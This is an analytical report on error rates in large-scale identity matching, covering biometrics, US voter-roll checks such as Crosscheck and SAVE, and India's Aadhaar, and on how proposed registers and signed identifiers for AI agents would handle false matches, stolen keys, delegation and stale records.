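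Algorithms have improved since then. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. The improvement over 2021 may be smaller than it looks, because NEC's figure may come from NIST's test of police photographs against a gallery of 1.6 million, where the same false positive rate is easier to achieve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of identification systems, announced that it ranked first on the 12-million gallery and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no absolute error rates. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the gaps between vendors are narrowing.

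Better algorithms do not remove the base-rate problem. Suppose an airport checks a million travellers against a watchlist that includes one in 10,000 of them, using a system with the error rates reported for NEC in 2024. The system would find almost all of the 100 listed travellers, but it would also return about 1,000 false matches, so only about 9% of its alerts would be right.

Extra information can make a strict threshold much less costly. NIST's results for one iris-recognition algorithm, updated in May 2026, cover a register of 500,000 people. The table shows the share of enrolled people the algorithm missed:

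| False positive identification rate | One eye | Both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 11.3% | 0.61% |

The stricter threshold made misses more than nine times as common with one eye but made little difference with both. Fingerprints also do well at strict thresholds. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that IDEMIA's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.03% at a false positive identification rate of 0.1% or lower, in a search of 1.6 million index-finger images.

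### Why verification escapes most of the growth

Verification compares a claimant with one record, so the size of the register does not affect the chance of a false match. At a false match rate of one in a million, an impostor who claims another person's identity has a one-in-a-million chance of success whether the register holds 1,000 people or 10 million. Honest users cannot cause false matches because the system compares them only with their own records. The expected number of false matches is the number of impostor attempts multiplied by the false match rate, so 10,000 attempts would produce an average of 0.01 false matches.

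Verification can therefore use a much looser threshold than a search of a large gallery. The default false match rate in NIST's one-to-one face test is one in a million. Searching a gallery of 12 million with a false positive identification rate of 0.1% requires a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on an algorithm that ranked 112th on border photographs, among more than 350 submitted to the test. That algorithm missed only 1.08% of true matches at the default rate.

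A good one-to-one result at a false match rate of one in a million is a poor guide to how an algorithm will perform in a large search. Klare (2025), who spoke for the face-recognition vendor ROC, notes in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* that the leading algorithms differ much more in one-to-many tests than in one-to-one tests. Klare wants one-to-one tests to also use false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million. NIST now requires new entrants to its one-to-many test to first reach a set standard in one-to-one verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

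False matches in verification still increase with the number of attempts. An attacker who can try one face against all 10 million accounts is effectively running a search, and should expect to get into ten of them. Limiting attempts is therefore part of keeping verification safe. False rejections also increase with use, and at a miss rate of 1.08%, 10 million honest attempts would produce 108,000 of them.

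Verification can confirm that a claimant fits a record, but it cannot show that the claimant has no second record under another name. To rule that out, whoever runs the register still has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. Verification also needs a claim to check. When an agent acts without presenting any identifier, investigators have to search for its operator, and the risk of a wrongful match again grows with the number of possible operators.

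## What happened when governments matched whole populations?

Governments have already matched records on this scale, and enough of the results are public to count some of the errors. American states compared their voter rolls to find people who had registered twice, and later ran the rolls through a federal database to find voters who were not citizens. India compared the fingerprints and irises of more than a billion people to prevent anyone from enrolling twice. Some of the errors came from confusing one person with another, but in many of the American cases, officials had found the right person and then relied on outdated information about them.

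### Crosscheck and voters who share a name and birth date

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a consortium of US states that pooled their voter registrations. Each state received a list of its registrations that matched one in another member state on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 the programme handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million. The next year it reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

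Two registrations with the same name and birth date may belong to two people, or to one person who moved and never cancelled the old registration. Double voting occurs only if one person votes under both. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated how often people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. A national file of 126 million vote records contained about three million pairs with the same name and birth date. Public voter files leave out Social Security numbers, so the researchers could rarely tell whether a pair was one person or two. Instead, they estimated the total number of double votes by subtracting the number of pairs expected by coincidence.

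They grouped the records by first name, last name and year of birth. Let n be the number of records in a group, m the number of pairs in it that share a birthday, and c the chance that two different people in the group share one. The estimated number of double votes is

(m − c × n(n − 1)/2) / (1 − c).

Suppose 200 voters called John Smith were all born in 1970, and birthdays fall evenly over the year, so c is 1/365. The group contains 19,900 pairs, and about 54.5 of them should share a birthday by chance. If the file contains 57 such pairs, the estimate is about 2.5 double votes. Nobody can tell which of the 57 pairs are double votes, but adding up the excess over all names and birth years gives a national estimate.

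Birthdays are unevenly spread. More people are born on weekdays and in autumn, and women called June are often born in June. Allowing for such patterns lowered the estimate of double votes by about a quarter. Changes in the popularity of first names matter far more, because people with the same first name are often close in age. An older method that ignored this would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same records, roughly ten times as many.

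About 14% of the vote records gave a birthday on the first of the month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. Two strangers with the same name and the same placeholder date look like one person. The researchers removed these records and those of seven states with unreliable data, which left 104 million votes and 763,133 matching pairs. An estimated 21,724 of the pairs were double votes, and the other 97% came from two different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, this is about one double voter in 4,000.

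### Errors in the record of who voted

Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because the method assumes that the file correctly shows who voted. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in the 2004 election because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own.

Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million of the voters in their cleaned file had a second, unused registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of those registrations as used, they would create about 21,000 apparent double votes, nearly all of the double votes the researchers had estimated. To check whether that error rate was plausible, the researchers compared paper poll books from 47 Philadelphia precincts with the electronic file for the 2010 election. The file showed a vote for 1% of the registrations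 that had none in the poll books. If that rate held nationally, the estimate of double voting would fall to about one per 13,000 votes.

The audit covered only one city, so it cannot establish the national rate, and it could not detect mistakes in the poll books themselves, such as the one that affected Jeter. But it shows that identifying a rare offence requires very accurate records of the offence as well as accurate matching. An error rate of about 1% would be harmless in a study of turnout, yet here it could account for half or more of the apparent offenders.

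### A rule that blocked 300 votes to stop one

Iowa gave the researchers its Crosscheck lists with an extra field, which showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Two different people have a one in 10,000 chance of sharing these digits, so a match almost always means that both records belong to the same person. Both numbers were available for 34,900 of the pairs on the 2012 list.

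| | Digits agree (one person) | Digits differ (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |

The list was more accurate for finding people with two registrations than for finding people who had voted twice. About 74% of its pairs were one person registered twice, but among the pairs where both registrations had voted, 99.5% were two different people. This is close to the 99.4% that the statistical method gave for the Crosscheck states.

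Crosscheck's guide advised members to cancel the older registration in a pair if the Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Both registrations in such a pair belong to one person, but in 2,542 of these pairs the voter had used only the older one. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented.

The older of two registrations can be the current one because people move back. Someone registers in one state, moves to a second and registers there, then returns to the first, where officials reactivate the original entry and keep its date. Also, some states record the date a registration began, while others record the date it last changed.

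Indiana wrote much of this rule into law, but told local officials to act on name and birth date alone. Among the Iowa pairs, that would also have affected voters who merely shared a name and birth date with someone else. With them included, the rule would have blocked about 800 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. Both ratios are rough because the data contained only seven double votes. Even with ten times as many, the safer version of the rule would still have blocked about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote. Officials also could not have applied the safer version to 65% of Iowa's pairs, because at least one Social Security number was missing.

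Goel and colleagues quote Kris Kobach, the Kansas official who championed Crosscheck, arguing that even one case of voter fraud is too many, a view that makes almost any number of mistaken cancellations acceptable. They also quote a Democratic legislator who made the opposite error by refusing to accept a single disenfranchised voter. Neither position helps set a threshold. Crosscheck eventually closed under a legal settlement over its security and accuracy, according to *The ‘SAVE’ Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025).

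### SAVE and the search for noncitizens

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system is a 40-year-old federal service for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. Before 2025, election officials could use it to check only one voter at a time, and they needed an immigration number that voter rolls rarely contain. That year, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter rolls. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported in February 2026 that, according to a senior official at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, his staff had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

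By then, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had published results. SAVE had flagged about 4,200 people, or roughly one in 8,000. In September the government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

The matching produced few flags, but in some places most of them were wrong. The table combines figures from ProPublica and The Texas Tribune with a later count for Travis County from The Washington Times (2026).

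| County | Voters flagged | Later cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |

In the two Missouri counties, "cleared" means the voters were no longer on a corrected list, which cut St. Louis County's total to 133 and Boone County's to 33. In Travis County, the state's driver's licence agency had already verified the voters' citizenship.

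Denton County's 14% is a minimum, because officials got a clear answer for only 26 of the 84 flagged voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them anyway. The other 58 gave no proof by the deadline, and the county removed them without knowing whether they were citizens. The true share of wrong flags could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The same problem affects the wider survey by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, which found that more than 5% of flagged voters in 97 Texas counties were citizens.

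A better estimate came in December 2026 from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that obtained detailed data from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22% of the people flagged were citizens, which is a false discovery rate. Applied to all 28,635 flags, that rate would mean about 6,300 wrongly flagged citizens, or one in 10,000 of the 65 million voters checked, though four jurisdictions may not be typical of 26 states. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes the same finding as one in five American voters, but at that rate SAVE would have wrongly flagged 13 million citizens.

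USCIS told Congress that its staff got the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Staff make these checks only when the databases contradict someone who claims to be a citizen. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which favours wider use of SAVE, told The Washington Times that 98% was good for a government programme. Even at that accuracy, a large share of flags can be wrong if most of the people checked are citizens. For example, if seven in every 100 people checked by hand are noncitizens, and staff judge 98% of each group correctly, about 21% of the resulting flags will be wrong.

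### Right person, outdated fact

Before most states had published any results, Swift and Huang warned that two people who share a name and birth date might be falsely matched, and that even a correctly matched record might be out of date. Many of SAVE's known errors seem to come from outdated records.

SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security data. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and Putterman (2026) explains that the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to report the change in person. If the Social Security record suggests that a voter is foreign-born, SAVE searches other databases. The most reliable evidence of naturalisation is in DHS's own files. According to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, however, until at least December 2025 SAVE could not search those files without an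 immigration number, which the Social Security record often lacks.

Some people never had a clear entry to update. USCIS told Congress that common errors involve people born abroad as citizens and children who became citizens automatically when a parent did. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a Texan on the October 2025 list who came from South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager more than ten years earlier.

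Missouri did not explain why its lists shrank. But when a state official asked why one voter had changed from noncitizen to citizen between two searches, USCIS replied that SAVE had since gained access to passport records. Those records provided more recent information about the same voter. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, quoted in *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, also lists improperly matched records as a cause of errors.

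A stale record is linked to the right voter, so it is not a false match in the sense used so far. Raising the score threshold or adding another identifying field makes it more certain that the record belongs to the voter, but doesn't update it. Only a newer or independent source can help, and that source may also be out of date. Votebeat reported that Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson told USCIS that driver's licence records were also sometimes wrong about current citizenship.

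An error can also come from misunderstanding what a record means. In July 2026, DHS said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending", so they had never been on the voter roll.

### What Utah found by checking in stages

Utah used SAVE more cautiously than most. It first compared its roll with driver's licence data, sent the unconfirmed voters to SAVE, and reviewed the remainder by hand. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026) gives these results:

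| Stage | Records examined | Confirmed citizens | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's licence data | 2,069,640 | 1,995,829 | 73,811 |
| SAVE | 71,256 | 62,339 | 8,917 |
| Manual review | 10,718 | 5,659 | 5,059 |

Some records in the manual stage lacked the details needed for a SAVE search. At the end, 27 people were confirmed noncitizens, 25 were likely noncitizens, and the status of the other 5,007 remained unknown.

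Utah's officials concluded that SAVE was reliable when it confirmed citizenship but not when it failed to. The results support this, since manual review confirmed the citizenship of more than half of the voters SAVE had not confirmed, mostly by going back to driver's licence data. SAVE also missed six of the 27 confirmed noncitizens because it had no matching record for them. It showed an immigration status for the other 21.

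SAVE also found no matching record for nearly all of the 5,007 unknown voters. About 2,000 had registered more than 20 years ago, when Utah did not require a licence or Social Security number. Under a new state law, they can vote only in federal races unless they provide proof of citizenship. In most of the earlier examples, a missed match let an offender escape, but here it leaves an eligible voter with only part of the ballot, because the state requires a positive match before it grants a full one.

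### Who is supposed to check the flags?

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, accepts that it cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad. He argues that SAVE only provides information and that states must decide what to do with it. Texas took a similar position towards its counties. A spokesperson for the secretary of state told The Texas Tribune that "the process is working exactly as it should" after some flagged voters turned out to be citizens.

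This defence depends on somebody checking before anyone acts, and that did not always happen. Missouri told counties to suspend flagged voters while the state was still verifying the list. Asked about this, its secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, called the question a "good point". Texas sent its list of 2,724 names to counties without first comparing it with the state's own licence records. DHS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation, and a county that clears a voter after the referral is too late to prevent it. The Washington Times counted more than 20,000 such referrals by March 2026.

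The Bipartisan Policy Center took a position between SAVE's critics and defenders, finding that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. Utah's results fit that finding, since SAVE cleared 87% of the voters it checked there and spared officials most of the manual work.

The courts have mostly dealt with other questions. In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded system because of how it pooled and disclosed personal data. In July another judge restored access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement. An appeals court then declined to lift the block, as Martinez (2026) reported in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*. In September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government use the system while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows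 Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

The majority reasoned that the block prevented individual checks, which federal law allows even in the 90 days before an election, when it forbids systematic removals. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

### Aadhaar and a billion enrolments

India's Aadhaar programme gives each resident a 12-digit number and tries to ensure that nobody gets two. It checks for duplicates by comparing each applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the population.

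The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, published its error rates in *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012). The test used a gallery of 84 million people. Among 4 million applicants who were not duplicates, the system wrongly flagged 2,309 as duplicates, or about 0.058%. Among 31,399 known duplicates, it missed 11, or 0.035%.

The first figure corresponds to one false match in roughly 150 billion comparisons, a far lower rate than a search on names and birth dates could achieve. If that rate stayed constant, an applicant facing a gallery of a billion would have a 0.7% chance of a false alarm. Enrolling the whole billion would produce about 3.4 million false alarms, or one for every 290 people. Human reviewers could manage that load, and the authority concluded that the system could serve the whole population without a significant loss of accuracy.

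The miss rate looks less reliable. An audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which reached parliament in 2022, found that the authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. At a miss rate of 0.035%, that many duplicates would have been missed only if people had made about 1.4 billion attempts to enrol twice, roughly one for every person in India. Either the system missed a far larger share of duplicates in practice than in the test, or many entered by routes the test did not cover, such as enrolments with poor fingerprints. Duplicates that are already known may also be easier to catch than the rest.

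### Who bore the errors, and what carries over to AI registers

A programme could report a tiny overall error rate and still cause problems for a particular group, because errors can fall unevenly. In the John Smith example, each voter shares a birthday with an average of about 0.55 namesakes born in the same year. For someone with only four such namesakes, the average is 0.01, about 50 times lower. SAVE's stale records mainly affected naturalised citizens. Utah's missing records affected many long-standing voters, and more than half of the 5,007 had given a birthplace in the United States. Fingerprint systems work less well for people whose fingers are worn by age or manual labour.

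Registers of AI agents would share several of these weaknesses. If few operators break the rules, small errors in activity logs could produce more false offenders than real ones, as mismarked votes may have done. Customers of the largest cloud providers would attract the most false matches because they share address ranges with so many others, much as people named John Smith share a name.

Outdated records may be a bigger problem for agents than for voters. A person usually naturalises once, but a cloud address can pass to a new customer within hours, and a company can sell the product that runs an agent while the register still lists the old owner. Anyone tracing an incident needs to know who held the address or account when it happened, so a register that overwrites old entries will sometimes identify the wrong party.

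The voter programmes are a poorer guide to evasion. Their errors mostly involved people who had no reason to hide, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect voters who register under deliberately misleading details. An operator who can open a new account in minutes has far more opportunity to register that way.

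## Which errors remain when agents are registered and carry signed identifiers?

The voter programmes had to infer identity from names and birth dates because many of the records they compared shared no reliable number. Several proposals would give AI agents such a number, with a digital signature to prove that the agent presenting it is entitled to use it. A website could then verify a claim instead of searching for a likely operator, and accidental false matches would almost disappear. A valid signature could still lead to a false or outdated register entry, and a thief could still sign with a stolen key. Operators who want to avoid blame could also leave their agents unregistered, which may be the largest gap.

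### What the proposals would register

In the most detailed proposal, Chan and colleagues would give a separate ID to each instance, or session, and even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer would start a new instance. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as past incidents or the name of the deployer, the company that runs the system. It need not name the user. They think a user's identity may belong in the ID only where the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it.

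Estonia plans to register agents under the person they act for. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", described in the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A user could, for example, allow an agent only to view data, or to act only within a financial limit. The government then allowed 12 days for comments on a draft law, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The original plan let individuals and companies register several agents each. But Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals will be able to register agents, and only one each. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's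 *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026).

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a July announcement from US Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a bill that would create a register at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The published text, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft without a bill number. It covers agents that act for consumers on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Companies that offer such agents would have to register, and so would people who run an agent only for personal use, because the draft counts them as providers. The draft does not require a separate entry for each agent or user.

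Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a worldwide register that gives each agent a permanent identifier, tied where possible to a physical security device. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing. The system allows for human operators but does not require them, so it could show that the same agent has returned without showing who is responsible for it.

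Two other schemes build on existing infrastructure. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, represents each agent as a token that belongs to a blockchain address. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees 20-character codes that identify companies, and a digitally signed version called the vLEI. A company could use its vLEI to vouch for its agents.

| Proposal | What receives an identifier | What the identifier leads to |
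|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A single session | The deployer, and sometimes the user |
| Estonia's agent code | An agent, at first one per person | A person |
| AI AGENT Act | A provider of agents | That provider |
| Drake | A long-lived agent | A security device or key |
| ERC-8004 | An agent | A blockchain address |
| GLEIF's vLEI | A company or its representative | That company |

None of these schemes covers all four links from an action to a party. Estonia's code connects an agent to a person, for example, but someone still has to show that this agent performed the action. A vLEI reliably identifies a company but doesn't show which of its thousand agents sent a message.

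### What a signature check proves

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The agent, or the software that runs it, keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. At enrolment, the register's operator checks who is applying and signs a certificate that contains the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry date. When the agent later visits a website, a full check goes as follows:

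1. The agent sends its certificate.
2. The website checks the register's signature on the certificate, using the register's public key. Changing even one character of the certificate would make this check fail.
3. The website confirms that the certificate has not expired and that the register has not revoked it.
4. The website sends the agent a new random number.
5. The agent signs the number with its private key and returns it.
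6. The website checks this signature with the public key in the certificate.

The random number prevents an eavesdropper from replaying a recorded exchange. Some systems leave out the last three steps and accept anyone who presents a valid credential, whether or not it was issued to them. Drake's draft includes a check that the presenter controls the key.

For two agents to be confused by accident, they would normally have to have the same key. Take 10 billion agents whose keys come at random from 2^128 possibilities, a deliberately low figure for modern signatures. They form about 5 × 10^19 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with the same key is

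5 × 10^19 / 2^128 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−19.

In the earlier example, a register of 10 million entries with a false match rate of one in a million produced 50 million false pairs. Here a register a thousand times larger would almost certainly produce none.

The calculation assumes that software picks keys at random, but it sometimes fails to. *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger et al., 2012) reported an internet scan in which 0.75% of web-server certificates shared keys because devices had generated them with too little randomness. A register can catch most such cases by refusing any public key already on file.

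Honest agents can also fail the check if someone forgets to renew a certificate or loses the private key. The website then turns away an agent whose register entry is accurate. How often these false non-matches happen depends on how well people maintain their systems, so their rate can't be estimated from the mathematics of signatures.

Passing the check proves only that whoever answered could use the private key. To stop attackers from using a genuine ID for their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to the agent's output, as existing content provenance standards do. They add that the website must also trust whoever issued the ID, and that even this trust does not guarantee that the information in the ID is accurate.

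### False names in the register

If someone enrols under a stolen identity, every later signature is valid but names the wrong person. Even a few such registrations can cause many wrongful attributions, because people who enrol under false names are more likely to cause harm.

Suppose a register lists a million operators, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) used another person's identity. Each year, one in 10,000 honest operators causes an incident that someone investigates, as does one in ten of those with false identities. Each group therefore causes about 100 incidents. About half of the incidents lead to an innocent person whose identity was used, although 99.9% of the register is correct and no signature check has failed.

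How many false names get registered depends on the checks at enrolment. Under the draft AI AGENT Act, the FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, or vouching for themselves. The FTC or a certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft makes registration the condition for access and does not mention waiting for the evaluation, so a provider with false details might be able to operate for almost six months before anyone checked them.

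A stricter register could require remote identity proofing. Applicants would photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software would compare the two. Kaniz Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial products on 3,991 people in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (2024). One product rejected 10.5% of genuine applicants, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, and performed about equally well for all the groups studied. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

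At a rejection rate of 10.5%, 105,000 of a million genuine applicants would fail on their first attempt. Some would pass on a second, but people with a worn document or an old photograph would probably fail again for the same reason. These figures don't show how often impostors get through, which is the error that causes wrongful attributions. Researchers can measure that error in a laboratory with prepared forgeries, but it is much harder to count in real use because a successful impostor looks like any other customer.

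Estonian residents already have state-backed electronic identities, so a register that relied on them would not need to examine documents again. Its false entries would more often come from people tricked into approving a registration, and a rule of one agent per person would limit how many entries an attacker could gain from each victim.

### One owner with many agents

Even when every entry in a register is accurate, the number of agents can be misleading about how many parties are behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, reported that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system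 or a person posting through a program.

Each of these agents could have a unique identifier and a valid signature without anyone noticing that they belonged together. If every owner had exactly 88 agents, there would be

17,000 × (88 × 87 / 2) ≈ 65 million

pairs of agents with the same owner. A register that lists agents without their owners misses all of these pairs. For someone trying to stop an abusive operator, that matters a good deal, since the average owner who lost one agent would still have 87 others.

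Moltbook recorded about 17,000 owner accounts for its 1.5 million agents, and the number of people may be lower because one person can control several accounts. A limit of one agent per person, which Estonia plans to start with, would have allowed only about 17,000 of the agents to register, or 1.1%. Much of the rest was probably bulk registration that nobody would miss. But people with a legitimate use for several agents would have to leave all but one unregistered or run them all under one code, which would make it harder to tell which agent had acted.

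### Hardware and personhood credentials

Drake's draft is meant to make duplicate identities harder to create. Its two highest tiers require either a TPM, a security chip built into many computers, or a PIV token, a portable device that stores a secret key. The manufacturer must have vouched for the device, and each device can support only one identity. The lower tiers accept keys that are easier to create in large numbers, held in protected areas of a processor, in virtual security chips or in ordinary software.

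If a token costs 50 dollars, 88 top-tier identities cost 4,400 dollars and 1.5 million cost 75 million dollars. Most pranksters could not afford to register agents on Moltbook's scale, but a well-funded operator could easily buy a few hundred. The limit also works only if there is a single register, because otherwise an operator could enrol the same device in several. Drake therefore wants one authoritative worldwide register, with competing companies handling enrolment.

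This design would put some honest operators at a disadvantage. An agent on a rented cloud machine will often have only a virtual chip, so it would qualify only for a lower tier. The register would also never let a retired device support a different identity, so someone who buys a used computer may find that its chip is still tied to the previous owner's agent. Websites could still accept the lower tiers, but the more weight they give them, the less the cost of hardware would deter duplicates.

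A permanent identifier also reduces privacy. Drake's identifiers contain no name or date, but they never change, and the draft presents this as an advantage because an agent can keep its history attached to them. Anyone who learns who runs an agent can then connect that person to everything the agent has done under the same identifier.

Personhood credentials limit duplicates by counting people instead of devices. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes an issuer that checks that an applicant is a real person who does not yet have a credential, then gives them exactly one. The holder can use it to create a different pseudonym for each website. A website can detect when two accounts have the same pseudonym, but the pseudonym does not reveal the holder's name, and two websites cannot compare pseudonyms to identify users they have in common.

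With such credentials, Moltbook could have limited each person to, for example, five agents without asking for anybody's name. It could also have banned a pseudonym and kept its owner from coming back under a new one. But the credentials would not help a victim who wanted to sue, because the design prevents websites from learning who holds them. Chan and colleagues also note that proofs of personhood in general identify a unique human anonymously but do not identify AI systems.

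To give each person only one credential, the issuer has to find people who apply twice, which requires the one-to-many searches that signatures were supposed to avoid. The issuer would wrongly flag some honest applicants as duplicates, as Aadhaar does. People who lack documents or refuse a biometric scan may get no credential. A person can also rent a credential to someone else, and if there are several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each.

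### Stolen keys and the dispute in Estonia

When a thief signs with a stolen key, the check succeeds and identifies the victim as the operator. If the thief wants the victim to take the blame, this is forged attribution. The exposed Moltbook database contained about 1.5 million of the agents' login keys, so anyone who found them could have posted as almost any agent on the site.

The risk at any moment depends on how often thieves obtain keys and how long they can use them. If thieves steal one key in 1,000 each year and owners take an average of 30 days to notice and revoke it, the share of keys in the wrong hands is

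0.001 × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.008%,

or about one in 12,000. In a register of a million agents, strangers could use about 82 of them on any given day. Cutting the delay to one day would reduce this to about three. As with false enrolments, stolen keys would account for a much larger share of harmful acts than of keys, because thieves steal them in order to use them.

Security chips make it difficult to copy a key out of a device, but they do not stop malicious software on the same machine from using the chip to sign something. They also do not help when people share access willingly. If ten employees use one registered agent, its signature correctly identifies their company but not which employee gave the instruction.

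Security was the main issue in the debate over Estonia's agent code. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design the country's digital government, submitted 11 pages of comments in which it called the draft contradictory, badly prepared and potentially dangerous. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. According to Daily Baltic, Ansper said that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as Estonia's ID card or its mobile equivalents. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, overall security could fall.

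Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This aim is clearer and more modest than the government's June announcement of "digital identities for AI agents", but it does not answer Ansper's objection. Without authentication, any agent could present another agent's code, and the code would be little better evidence than the username "OpenAIResearcher" was on DseWiki.

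Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what a register entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline for comments, and no ministry did.

ComplexDiscovery also describes a paper by an Estonian working group, which argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce the agent's limits. For instance, a bank could refuse any payment above 100 euros made by an agent. That would limit what a thief could do with a stolen key, although the bank's records would still show the victim's agent as the payer.

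### Agents that hand work to other agents

Delegation can make a correct identification useless. A user's agent may hire a travel company's agent, which asks a third agent to make a booking. If something goes wrong, the signature on the booking correctly identifies the third agent's operator, but the instruction that caused the problem may have come from the user or the travel company. Even when the user is known, it may be unclear what they authorised. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) points out in *Reason Reserve / Aruait* that permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act on it. Authorising an agent to carry out a task also does not specify when a person must approve or sign.

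Chan and colleagues suggest linking the ID of each new instance to the ID of the one that created it. In their example, a user asks an AI system to run an influence campaign, and it creates many more instances, each targeting one person. If the links are intact, an investigator can follow them back to the original instance.

When agents create other agents, a missing link between an agent and its creator makes more agents untraceable the closer it is to the top of the tree. Suppose one agent creates ten others, each of those creates ten more, and each of those creates another ten, for a total of 1,110. If one of the first ten lacks a link to its creator, an investigator cannot trace that agent or its 110 descendants back to the original, which is a tenth of all the agents created. A missing link at the bottom affects only one agent. Someone who wants to hide could therefore place a single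 unregistered agent directly below the original.

Under the AI AGENT Act, an agent could pass a user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the other agent would have the same duties. The provider would be responsible for a pattern of violations by its agents, so a regulator would not always need to find the user.

A provision on record-keeping could make these errors harder to find. Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do for a user and show them to that user on request, except for records the user has told the agent to delete. The exception presumably exists to protect privacy, but unless another law requires the provider to keep a copy, it could also let a user who has caused harm remove much of the evidence.

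### Agents that change hands

A register entry can be correct at enrolment and wrong a year later, much like the citizenship records that SAVE relied on. If 20% of agents change hands each year and owners update the register only at an annual renewal, the average update comes six months late. At any given time, then, about

20% × 0.5 = 10%

of entries name a previous owner. Updates within a week would reduce this to about 0.4%.

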